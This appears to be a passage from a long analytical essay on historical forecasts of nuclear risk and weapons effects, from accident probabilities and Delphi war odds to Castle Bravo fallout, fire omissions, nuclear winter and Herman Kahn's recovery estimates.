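The American stockpile was growing fast in the late 1950s, so most of the handling of weapons was still to come. But the estimated chance of avoiding an accident depends heavily on the starting assumption, which an accident-free record cannot settle. An analyst who gives small probabilities more weight than large ones, in proportion to 1/√*p*, would put the chance of getting through ten times as many further operations without an accident at 30 per cent, instead of the 9 per cent that equal weights give.

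RAND's recommendations did not depend on the exact probability. Its memorandum *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons and sensors that would stop a warhead from firing outside an authorised attack. An obituary of Madansky from Tifereth Israel, a synagogue in Greenport, credits his work at RAND with recommending coded locks and approval by at least two people for a launch. These locks became the Permissive Action Links that the American military still uses. A lock reduces the risk of an unauthorised explosion whether that risk is 1 in 100 a year or 1 in a million. A probability is still useful for deciding how much money and military readiness a lock is worth.

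### Accidents without an explosion

In *Accidental War*, written in the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller mention fifty known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear detonation. Some people took this as proof that the safety systems worked, and others as a sign that the luck would not last. In a chapter of the volume edited by Scouras, Andrew Bennett counts thirteen close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation.

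The best-known accident happened at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, when a B-52 broke up in the air and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb had four safety devices. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues (2015), *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*, writes that one device broke in the crash and two others stopped working when the aircraft came apart. Arms Control Wonk (2013) quotes a memo in which Parker Jones of Sandia wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

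This accident shows how multiplying failure rates can go wrong. If each of the four devices failed independently once in 100 trials, exactly three of them would fail together about once in 250,000 trials. But at Goldsboro the failures had a common cause, because the break-up that dropped the bomb also damaged its safety devices. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and in a crash they are not.

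The record without an accidental nuclear detonation is also shorter than it looks, because it covers several kinds of weapon and ways of handling them. Crews usually kept the nuclear capsule of some early weapons separate, so an accident could set off the conventional explosive but not cause a nuclear explosion (Department of Defense, 1986). Weapons with the nuclear material permanently sealed inside entered the stockpile only in 1957. After crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, and designers later introduced explosives that were much harder to set off by accident.

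Even if conditions had never changed, we could learn little from the record about most of the numbers from the 1950s. The table shows the probability of having no accidental explosion in the 71 years since the Army's study if such explosions happened as often as the Army was willing to accept.

| Size of explosion | Army's peacetime limit | Chance of none in 71 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 a year | 99.9% |
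| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 a year | 99.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 3 in 10,000 a year | 98% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 a year | 87% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 a year | 57% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 a year | 3% |

For the smallest weapons, the clean record is fairly good evidence that the true rate was below the Army's limit. For the largest, it is almost no evidence, because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the limit, would still leave a 93 per cent chance of no explosion. The goal of 1 in 10 million per bomb is just as hard to test. If 20,000 bombs each had a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the goal, there would still be an 82 per cent chance that none of them ever went off by accident.

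### The odds of another world war

War between the superpowers had no components to test, so RAND asked experts. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a panel on war prevention, one of six that answered Delphi questionnaires. In June 1963 and January 1964, its members estimated the probability of "another major war". The medians were 10 per cent within ten years and 25 per cent within twenty-five.

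The panel's forecasts, a 10 per cent chance of war within 10 years and a 25 per cent chance within 25, both amount to about 1 per cent a year. If the chance of war is *p* every year, then (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.90 gives *p* = 1.05 per cent, and (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.75 gives 1.14 per cent. The forecasts were consistent with each other, but anyone who simply felt that war had a 1 per cent chance each year would have given the same two answers.

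The panel thought a war would most probably grow out of a political crisis (45 per cent) or a smaller war already under way (37 per cent). It gave inadvertence 11 per cent, or about 1 chance in 900 each year at these odds. A surprise attack in quiet times, the danger RAND had spent years working on, came last at 7 per cent.

Members became more optimistic over the seven months between the two questionnaires, during which the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Nobody who answered both times raised their ten-year estimate, and the median cut was a fifth. The panel also estimated how much its favourite preventive measures would reduce the danger. With those measures assumed, the group's median ten-year estimate fell by 75 per cent, but Gordon and Helmer found that the median of the members' individual reductions was only 25 per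 cent. The panel was so small that the result depended a great deal on the method used to summarise it.

The twenty-five years ended in early 1989 without a major war, the outcome to which the panel had given a 75 per cent chance. This barely distinguishes the panel's forecast from others. It favours a forecaster who had given the same outcome a 99 per cent chance over the panel by odds of only about 4 to 3.

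The forecast by C. P. Snow, the English novelist and former physicist, is easier to score. In a speech to American scientists in December 1960, Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race went on and more countries joined it. Even a 95 per cent chance over ten years implies a risk of about 26 per cent a year. No bomb went off by accident or in war during those ten years.

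The economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose advice Gordon and Helmer acknowledged, made a similar argument without a deadline. He wrote that human beings cannot build anything infallible, so the laws of probability "virtually guarantee" an accidental explosion some day. Any constant risk above zero does add up to near-certainty, but how long that takes depends on the size of the risk. A risk of 1 per cent a year takes about 300 years to reach 95 per cent, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year takes about 300,000 years. A forecast with no date can't be proved wrong, and we can't use it to judge how long we have, which is the practical question.

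The world has gone 81 years without another nuclear attack. The highest yearly probability, *p*, that this record does not rule out at the usual 95 per cent level is the one at which 81 years without an attack would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05 gives 3.6 per cent, and the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of years gives 3.7 per cent. At the 1964 panel's figure of 1 per cent a year, 81 years without an attack would happen about 44 per cent of the time, so the record is consistent with that figure, though it fits a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 even better.

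A record without a catastrophe can therefore rule out high risks but not low ones. DCScience gets this wrong when it concludes from 70 years without an explosion that the average wait for one is, with 95 per cent confidence, between 19 and 2,765 years. The lower figure follows from the record, but the upper one would follow if a bomb had gone off in the seventieth year, because an explosion that early would be surprising if the average wait were much longer. No bomb went off, so the record also fits an average wait of a million years.

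All these calculations assume that the risk is the same every year, but October 1962, the month of the Cuban Missile Crisis, may account for a large part of the total risk.

### Reading the near misses

Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that near misses hold information that a simple count throws away. One example is a coin that has come up tails 66 times in a row but once wobbled on its edge before it fell. The other is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accident until July 2000, when a tyre burst, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Before then, Concorde's tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than one failure in ten had punctured a tank. Engineers could have seen the danger by studying the tyre failures and tank punctures, and estimating the later steps from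 fires on other aircraft.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, gathered the material for a similar analysis of war. They set out 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin, from deliberate attack to false alarm, and compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They declined to calculate a probability because that requires knowing how close each incident came to war, which experts disagree about. Some scholars think several incidents came very close, but Bruno Tertrais argues that none has since 1945.

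The disagreement can be wide, as it is over the most famous incident. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov only calmed the captain down, and the submarine never came close to firing. Hellman suggests a probability of around 25 per cent that the crew would have used the torpedo, reasoning that one of the two officers wanted to. If the second account is right, the figure should be close to zero.

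Hellman estimates the overall risk of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, with a range from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. Hellman rules out 10 per cent a year as too high because, counting from 1955, the world had gone 66 years without a nuclear war by 2021. Hellman rules out 0.1 per cent as too low because it would mean that deterrence could last about a thousand years. At one major crisis every 66 years, that would bring about fifteen crises, and Hellman doubts that the world could survive them all.

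This last step depends on how dangerous such a crisis is. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. At one in three, the chance of surviving fifteen such crises is about 1 in 400, and Hellman's argument against 0.1 per cent holds. At Bundy's odds the chance is 86 per cent, and the argument fails. Multiplying one crisis per 66 years by each man's odds gives a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent for Kennedy and 0.015 per cent for Bundy. Most of the uncertainty in the final number therefore comes from judging how dangerous one month in 1962 was. Hellman proposes asking experts for this probability, but there is no record of such judgements to test theirs against.

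Other estimates are also near 1 per cent a year. In 1970, officials at the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a median of 0.5 per cent a year, and those at the Office of Civil Defense gave a mean of 2 per cent. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren 2013) uses Bayesian methods to estimate a better than even chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years, or a little over 1 per cent a year. Much of this agreement may come from people reasoning in the same way rather than from independent evidence. When Hellman asks people how long deterrence will last, most think ten years is too short and a thousand too long, which leaves a hundred, or about 1 per cent a year.

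Evidence about near misses also emerges late. The world learned in 1992 that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons for use against an American invasion, and learned about the submarine's torpedo only in 2002. The experts who gave RAND their odds in 1963 knew neither fact. Historians may find other incidents, and may also find that some well-known ones were less dangerous than people thought.

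Although these estimates differ widely, they can still inform a decision. Hellman applies the Army's 1955 reasoning to an all-out war that kills 100 million Americans. For such a war to kill no more people on average than natural disasters do, its probability would have to be below 1 in 200,000 a year. Hellman's 1 per cent is 2,000 times this limit, and the 0.015 per cent that follows from Bundy's odds is still 30 times the limit. The probability falls below the limit only if the chance of nuclear war in October 1962 was less than about 1 in 3,000 and no other route to war added much. Someone who agrees with Tertrais might believe this, but the absence of a nuclear war so far is not enough to establish it.

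## Which forecasts of nuclear weapons' effects held up?

The United States set off about two hundred nuclear bombs in the open air between 1945 and 1962 and measured their effects, though nobody could run a similar test of a nuclear war. Physicists could therefore check many of their forecasts of what a bomb would do, and some were very accurate. The worst errors came from mechanisms that the forecasts left out.

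### Blast

The blast forecasts rested on a simple rule that a bomb releasing *W* times as much energy as another produces the same pressure at ∛*W* times the distance. The pressure at the front of a blast wave depends on the bomb's energy per cubic metre of air the wave has swept through. Because the wave spreads in all directions, that volume of air is proportional to the cube of the distance travelled.

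A 1-megaton bomb has 50 times the yield of a 20-kiloton bomb. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so if the smaller bomb wrecks brick houses up to a mile away, the larger one wrecks them up to about 3.7 miles away. The wrecked area grows by a factor of 3.7², or about 14, so fifty small bombs on separate targets do far more blast damage than one bomb with the same total yield.

The US government's handbook, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, first appeared in 1957, and its 1977 edition states that full-scale tests confirmed the rule up to the megaton range. The rule works, with some corrections. For example, thin air at high altitude weakens the wave, and the pressure from a larger bomb lasts longer, which does more damage to buildings that bend before they break. In *Whole World on Fire*, the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden credits the Air Force with predicting blast damage very well.

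### Would the air catch fire?

During the war, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction could spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Their colleagues were still joking about it minutes before the first test in July 1945. James Conant, a senior administrator who watched the flash, thought for a moment that the reaction had started.

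Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere in LA-602, a report for the Los Alamos laboratory in August 1946. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei would add energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast electrons would lose it as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses.

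Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they assumed practically every collision between nuclei caused a fusion. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, at a factor of about 1.6, when the air was hotter than 100 billion degrees. To start a reaction at that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius. This would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

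They were right, partly because their method did not require the true rate of fusion, only a showing that even an exaggerated rate was too low. They also noted that their main calculation left out a process that makes ignition harder, in which electrons pass extra energy to light. Even so, they ended the report by allowing that some more complicated kind of burning was conceivable and calling for further work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

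#### Compton's three in a million

LA-602 gives no probability of igniting the atmosphere. The figure of three in a million, which popular accounts often attribute to the physicists, goes back to a second-hand account that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, some fourteen years after the first test. Her article was about the physicist Arthur Compton, who had run the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided that the work should go ahead only if calculations put the chance below three in a million. This was a limit on acceptable risk, like the Army's limits on accidental explosions, and not an estimate of the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* contrasts Buck's story with the physicists' conclusion that no nuclear bomb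 could create the necessary conditions. The "Compton constant", a proposed estimate of the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, is nevertheless named after Compton because of this figure.

A calculation like LA-602 could hardly have shown that the risk was below Compton's limit. When an argument concludes that something is impossible, the remaining risk is that the argument is wrong. If one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the disaster would really happen in one in ten of those flawed cases, the risk is 1 in 10,000. That is over thirty times Compton's limit, however large the margins in the calculation. Los Alamos made a serious mistake about a different fusion reaction eight years later.

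### The yield of Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected 5 or 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen, and 40 per cent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. A neutron splits lithium-6 into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses with the heavy hydrogen, releasing a great deal of energy. The designers had treated the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, as inert. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, producing extra tritium, which The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* describes as a "tritium bonus".

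According to the hobby site Sonicbomb, Bravo and one other bomb in the series had more than twice their predicted yield, and a third, Koon, fell far short of its predicted yield.

But the designers had also supplied a worst-case yield, which held up. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that the task force asked how large the yield could be and received a figure that allowed for 15 megatons. The task force based its precautions for people on this limit and its precautions for equipment on the most probable yield. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had aircraft keep a distance suited to an even larger explosion, which may have saved their crews.

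The error in the yield also mattered less for blast than its size suggests. The reach of a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb with 2.5 to 3 times the expected yield does the same damage only 36 to 44 per cent further out.

### Fallout a hundred miles away

Bravo's worst consequence was its fallout, which gave about 665 islanders excessive doses of radiation. In the 1940s, the physicist Frederick Reines had already reviewed the evidence on contamination from explosions near the ground in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, and had estimated how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air worldwide in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947). American planners therefore knew about heavy fallout close to a bomb and thin fallout across the globe, but they did not expect dangerous amounts to land within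 hours on islands a hundred miles away.

In 1952 a bomb called Mike exploded with a yield of 10.4 megatons, and searchers could account for only about 5 per cent of its debris. Many wrongly concluded that the rest was trapped in the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather, and would lose most of its radioactivity before it came down. Much of it had probably fallen into the sea, but nobody used the ocean surface to map fallout until May 1954, two months after the Bravo test.

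The planners did not fully trust the trapping theory and added safety margins. They counted fallout for twelve hours instead of six, included smaller particles than before, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But they still modelled the source as a column of debris 15 miles wide that reached to the base of the stratosphere. They thought anything higher would take more than twelve hours to fall. The head of Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across and dropped grains of coral up to half a millimetre wide. Fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, in less than five hours. The extra margins did not help much, because most of the debris came from a part of the cloud that the model left out.

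The cube-root rule also failed to predict Bravo's fallout. Before the test, naval scientists had scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton surface explosion in Nevada to the yields of the Castle bombs. Afterwards they repeated the calculation with Bravo's actual yield and the cube-root rule, which stretched the Nevada pattern by a factor of about 24. The inhabited atolls were still far outside the predicted danger area. Blast depends mostly on the energy released and the air it passes through, but fallout also depends on how high the cloud rises, how the wind blows at each height, and what sort of ground the bomb digs up.

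Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this explanation because the wind forecast at the important heights was off by only about 10 degrees, well within normal error. They also argue that the atolls would have received fallout even if the bomb had exploded as designed. A 7-megaton bomb in the same series produced a cloud almost as high, and every test at Bikini that spring left measurable contamination on Rongelap. Even a perfect forecast of the wind and the yield would therefore not have kept the islanders safe.

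The correct account of the fallout took time to establish. Researchers at RAND, the Air Force and a naval laboratory produced three different fallout maps that all fitted the measurements from the islands. When oceanographers surveyed the sea after a similar test, their results matched the naval map best and the Air Force map worst. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a handbook that was very reliable on blast, nevertheless included the Air Force map in its 1977 edition.

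### The pulse from space

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion put out street lights and set off burglar alarms in Honolulu, about 900 miles away. A forecast based on blast would have predicted no damage on the ground, because there is almost no air at the height of the explosion to carry a blast wave.

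The cause was an electromagnetic pulse, a short and powerful burst of radio waves. Gamma rays from the bomb hit the upper atmosphere and knocked electrons out of air molecules. The earth's magnetic field bent the electrons' paths, and as they turned they all radiated at nearly the same moment. Such a pulse reaches everywhere within sight of the explosion. For an explosion 250 miles up, that is a circle about 1,400 miles in radius.

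Physicists had known since the first test that nuclear explosions produce electrical signals, and they shielded their instruments against them. But an earlier estimate for high-altitude explosions left out the turning of electrons in the earth's magnetic field, so it predicted a much weaker signal than the Starfish Prime test produced. Conrad Longmire of Los Alamos worked out the mechanism after the test. Starfish Prime also left a belt of trapped electrons around the earth, which damaged several satellites and lasted longer than most people had expected.

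### The fires that planners did not count

Fire burned much of Hiroshima, so it should have been the hardest effect to overlook. *Book Review on Fire*, a blast specialist's letter in Physics Today, says the American surveyors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki complained that fire damage made blast damage harder to assess. They had been told to measure blast. For decades afterwards, official estimates of the damage from American nuclear attacks left out fire.

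Eden traces this to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. To destroy a particular factory, a planner needs to know what pressure will bring it down, so the Air Force recruited experts on structures and supported their research. Fire damage seemed too hard to predict because it depended on the weather and on what was inside the buildings. Other parts of the government did study fire. In the early 1960s, for example, Rogers and Miller reviewed for the Office of Civil Defense how nuclear weapons ignite fires and how those fires spread.

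Leaving out fire mattered more as bombs grew. Heat from the fireball spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius, so in perfectly clear air the distance at which it can ignite things grows with the square root of the yield, while the distance of blast damage grows with the cube root. The table shows both distances as multiples of those for a 20-kiloton bomb.

| Yield | Reach of blast damage | Reach of heat in clear air |
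|---|---|---|
| 20 kilotons | 1 | 1 |
| 300 kilotons | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 megaton | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 15 megatons | 9.1 | 27 |

Real air absorbs some of the heat, so the last column overstates its reach, especially for the largest bombs, but fire does outgrow blast as bombs get larger. At Hiroshima blast and fire destroyed roughly the same area, so counting only blast missed little there, but it could miss most of the destruction from a hydrogen bomb. Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton bomb above the Pentagon, and Burr (2004) summarises the result as a burned area much larger than the area damaged by blast. The blog post *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates* puts the radius of the firestorm at two to five times that of the blast for almost all strategic weapons, which would mean 4 to 25 times the area.

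Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, claims only that for larger weapons near cities, in most weather, fire damage probably reaches farther than blast damage and is about as predictable. The physicists Harold Brode and Theodore Postol held this view. Another group of officials and engineers, who modelled how fire spreads on a smaller scale, thought that firestorms could not be predicted. The Pentagon came close to adding fire to its war plans but decided against it in 1992. Eden sides with Brode and Postol but admits that their account may turn out to be wrong.

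In the Physics Today review *Whole World on Fire*, Peter Zimmerman objected that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably until the 1980s. Eden (2005) replied in *Book Review on Fire* that Zimmerman had described the Pentagon example as a 100-kiloton bomb on the ground, when it was a 300-kiloton bomb at 1,500 feet. Zimmerman's objection is still a fair defence of the early planners, but it cannot explain the 1992 decision. Even in the 1950s, leaving fire out amounted to estimating its damage at zero, and a rough guess would almost certainly have been better.

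Planners seem to have neglected the subject because they were in the habit of thinking only about targets. Eden found no sign that they avoided it out of horror. When someone at a briefing on the war plan asked how many people it would kill, the officer answered that the briefing was about operations against military targets, and carried on.

### Ozone and smoke

LA-602 examined whether nitrogen in the air would fuse. The dangerous reaction turned out to be a more ordinary one, in which the heat of the fireball combines nitrogen with oxygen to form nitric oxide. A large bomb carries the nitric oxide into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light. There it takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, becoming nitrogen dioxide, and then gives that atom to a free oxygen atom. This restores the nitric oxide, so a single molecule can destroy many ozone molecules.

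Bomb scientists missed the threat to the ozone layer because hardly anyone understood the chemistry. In 1970 Paul Crutzen described how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and in 1971 Harold Johnston warned that a fleet of supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer. Researchers began to ask what bombs would do to it only after Johnston's warning. In 1975 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that a war of 10,000 megatons could remove 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere. The forecast depended on very large bombs, because smaller ones do not lift much nitric oxide as high as the ozone layer. The average warhead was already getting smaller.

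The 1975 study considered the dust that explosions throw up but not the smoke from burning cities. Crutzen and John Birks noticed the smoke in 1982 while preparing an article on the atmosphere after a nuclear war. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a 5,000-megaton war could cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C, which became known as nuclear winter. Smoke was overlooked partly because planners had not counted fires and so had no reason to count their smoke. Yet SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* notes that the rain over Hiroshima in 1945 was at times black and oily, which shows both that burning cities produce a lot of soot and that rain can quickly wash some of it out.

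Scientists have argued ever since about how much soot would stay in the atmosphere. The 1983 model left out the oceans, which store heat, and by 1986 models that included them predicted much milder cooling. Interest revived in 2007, and the studies surveyed in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* predict that cooling would start within weeks and be greatest two to three years after the war. Some researchers dispute how severe it would be. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided.

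*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is the National Academies' independent review, requested by Congress. Its committee ran no models, but followed the chain from detonations to fires, soot, climate and harvests, and found that the uncertainty grows at every step. Nobody knows well how much fuel a modern city contains, how rubble burns, or how much soot the rain would remove. The committee proposed that several groups run their models on the same scenarios, including wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads. A forecast of how a country would recover depends on these answers because it must include an assumption about the harvest.

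### Did omissions cause the largest errors?

The record mostly supports the claim that leaving out a mechanism does more harm than measuring one badly. The ratio of actual to predicted effect is a poor way to compare these errors, because it is infinite whenever a forecast omits a real effect. The area of serious damage is a fairer measure. An error of 2.5 to 3 times in Bravo's yield changes the area of blast damage by a factor of about two. The blast from 15 megatons at ground level would flatten houses over roughly 150 square miles, while the Atomic Energy Commission later estimated that Bravo's fallout had threatened lives over about 7,000 square miles, nearly fifty times the area.

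One of three complications is that some omissions are minor. The designers of Bravo left out a fusion reaction, which caused a threefold error that was within their own worst-case estimate.

Forecasters can also include mechanisms that do not exist. Commander Pate, the weather officer of the Castle task force, suspected that hydrogen bombs might set off typhoons. He also believed that the stratosphere would trap most of the debris. In March 1953 he therefore suggested that the task force avoid causing bad weather by relaxing a rule that protected inhabited islands from fallout. The rule required high winds to carry the cloud away from those islands. The task force kept it, and when it studied the weather during the 1954 tests, it found no significant effect.

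The third complication is that a forecast can include a mechanism and still be inaccurate. Everyone in the dispute over nuclear winter now agrees that cities burn and that smoke blocks sunlight. The main problem is measuring quantities, such as how many tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere. Disagreement about these quantities leads to forecasts that range from modest cooling to worldwide famine.

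The two kinds of error are also hard to tell apart. The Bravo planners knew that some debris would enter the stratosphere, but they wrongly assumed that none of it would come down soon enough to matter. This could be called an omitted source of fallout or a bad estimate of the fraction of debris that would stay trapped. The planners had fixed that value without measuring it, and their safety margins applied to other parts of the calculation.

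Testing may be the main reason forecasts of blast held up better than the rest. Physicists measured blast at almost every explosion and corrected their predictions as they went. The Bravo test revealed the fallout problem, and Starfish Prime revealed the electromagnetic pulse fifteen months before a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space came into force. Mass fire, ozone loss and nuclear winter depend on many bombs or on burning cities, which no test could supply.

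## Could anyone predict survival and recovery after a nuclear attack?

In 1957 RAND used its own money to study how much of the United States would survive a nuclear war and how long the survivors would take to rebuild it. RAND physicist Herman Kahn worked with about twenty specialists, who spent an average of four months each on the study. RAND published their findings in 1958 as *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense*. The answers depended on what millions of survivors would do as well as on blast and fallout.

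The study concluded that a nuclear war would be an enormous but limited catastrophe, and that measures taken beforehand could greatly reduce it. Kahn thought most people pictured such a war as the end of history, and that experts often had an even more lurid picture. He argued for the study's conclusions before Congress in June 1959, in hearings published as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959), and developed the argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960).

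### From bombs to years

Kahn estimated deaths from the size of the attack and the quality of the shelters. He also estimated how much industry the attack would leave, and from that, how many years recovery would take.

Analysts had to assume how large a Soviet attack would be. Burr (2023) describes an official 1958 study that assumed 553 weapons with a total yield of over 2,000 megatons would hit the United States in 1961, and estimated that 50 million of 179 million people would die. Once analysts had chosen an attack, they could draw circles around the targets and count the people inside. A Defense Department physicist told the 1959 hearings that a 10-megaton bomb would bring down brick apartment houses up to 7 miles away. These counts were fairly reliable for blast, but they usually left out fire.

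The physics behind shelters was also good. The intensity of fallout radiation drops to a tenth of its one-hour level after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks, so people who spend two weeks behind thick walls avoid most of the radiation. Kahn proposed a $500 million shelter programme, which he thought might save 20 to 50 million lives. The largest item was $150 million to find, label and stock existing buildings that would keep out fallout, and another $100 million would buy radiation meters. He described these sums as "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments".

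To estimate recovery, Kahn split the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest cities and a "B country" of smaller towns and countryside. The B country had well over 100 million people and a lot of wealth. He thought the B country could probably survive the complete destruction of the A country and rebuild it in about ten years. In the study's forecast, the economy would return to half its pre-war level within a year and fully recover in 5 to 15 years, given reasonable preparations.

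If output is at half its full level after the first year, restoring it in the next four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and restoring it in the next fourteen requires about 5 per cent. West Germany's economy grew by about 8 per cent a year in the 1950s, so the range was not absurd for a country with a working government, sound money and rich allies. The hard part was predicting whether the United States would still have these. Kahn told Congress that "we have no faith in that calculation". Nobody knew how to make it, and he could not say whether it was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

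### The table in *On Thermonuclear War*

Kahn's best-known numbers are in a short table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which pairs American deaths with the years needed for economic recovery. It pairs 2 million deaths with 1 year, 5 million with 2, 10 million with 5, 20 million with 10, 40 million with 20, 80 million with 50, and 160 million, most of the population at the time, with 100. Kahn argued that a leader should care a great deal which of these wars the country had, even though all of them are horrible.

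An analyst could derive the deaths in this table from maps and bomb yields, but the recovery times look more like one judgement scaled up and down, perhaps from the ten years for rebuilding the big cities, than seven separate calculations. They are 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 years, the series used for banknotes. Recovery takes about half a year per million dead in the first five rows and a little over 0.6 in the last two.

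The pairing of deaths with recovery times also depends on an unstated assumption that deaths and damage rise together. Evacuation and shelters are meant to reduce deaths without reducing damage. If the people of the A country left before the bombs fell, few of them would die, but Kahn still expected rebuilding to take about ten years, the time his table gives for 20 million dead.

Deaths can even make recovery look faster if it is measured by output per head. Suppose an attack destroys half the country's factories and houses. If nobody dies, each person has half as much capital as before, but if a third of the population dies, each survivor has three quarters as much. So the long recoveries at the bottom of the table must come from the destruction and disorder that Kahn assumed would accompany the deaths.

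### What the chain depended on

Kahn's team had considered what would happen if the country suffered only fallout, if it lost only its evacuated cities, and if a third of its people died, and had judged each case manageable on its own. Kahn told Congress that the team had never looked at what would happen if all three came at once. This was a serious gap, because recovery in each case relies on resources that another case removes. Rebuilding a city in ten years takes builders, who may be among the dead, and food from farms that may be contaminated. Kahn said his belief that such interactions would not be decisive for an attack of the size before the committee was "not strongly held, but moderately strongly held". He was certain that they mattered for larger attacks.

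Kahn's forecast of rapid recovery also depended on people eating contaminated food. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the bombs, gets into milk and then into bones. Kahn suggested grading food by its contamination, with the cleanest for children and pregnant women and the worst for people over 40 or 50, who would probably die of something else before bone cancer developed. He told an official at the Atomic Energy Commission that the second and third grades might differ in price by 5 or 10 cents a quart. The official thought the difference would be at least $50. Kahn conceded that recovery would not be fast if people refused the food.

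Kahn thought his calculations were more likely to be too low than too high, because they left out effects that nobody had thought of. The later discovery that smoke from burning cities might ruin harvests supports him. But he also gave an example of the opposite error. Before the weapons tests, he said, a scientist would probably have overestimated the strontium in people's bones by a factor of ten. A cautious scientist who then added a safety factor of ten would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred, and might have advised the country to give up farming.

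### The limits of production

In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, the RAND economist Sidney Winter (1963) asked how much the surviving workers, machines and materials could produce at most, and whether that would be enough to support the population, replace worn-out equipment and meet other urgent needs. He did not predict what would happen after a war. Because survivors could live for a while on goods already in warehouses, he counted a solution as satisfactory only if it could last.

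Survivors must restore production before their stocks run out. In an invented example, they need 100 units of food a month, have 600 in store and can produce only 40 in the first month. If production rises by 5 units a month, they use 390 units of the store before production meets their needs. If it rises by 3 a month, the store is empty after sixteen months, when production has reached only 85, and people starve even though production has risen every month. The physical losses are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how quickly people get farms and railways working again.

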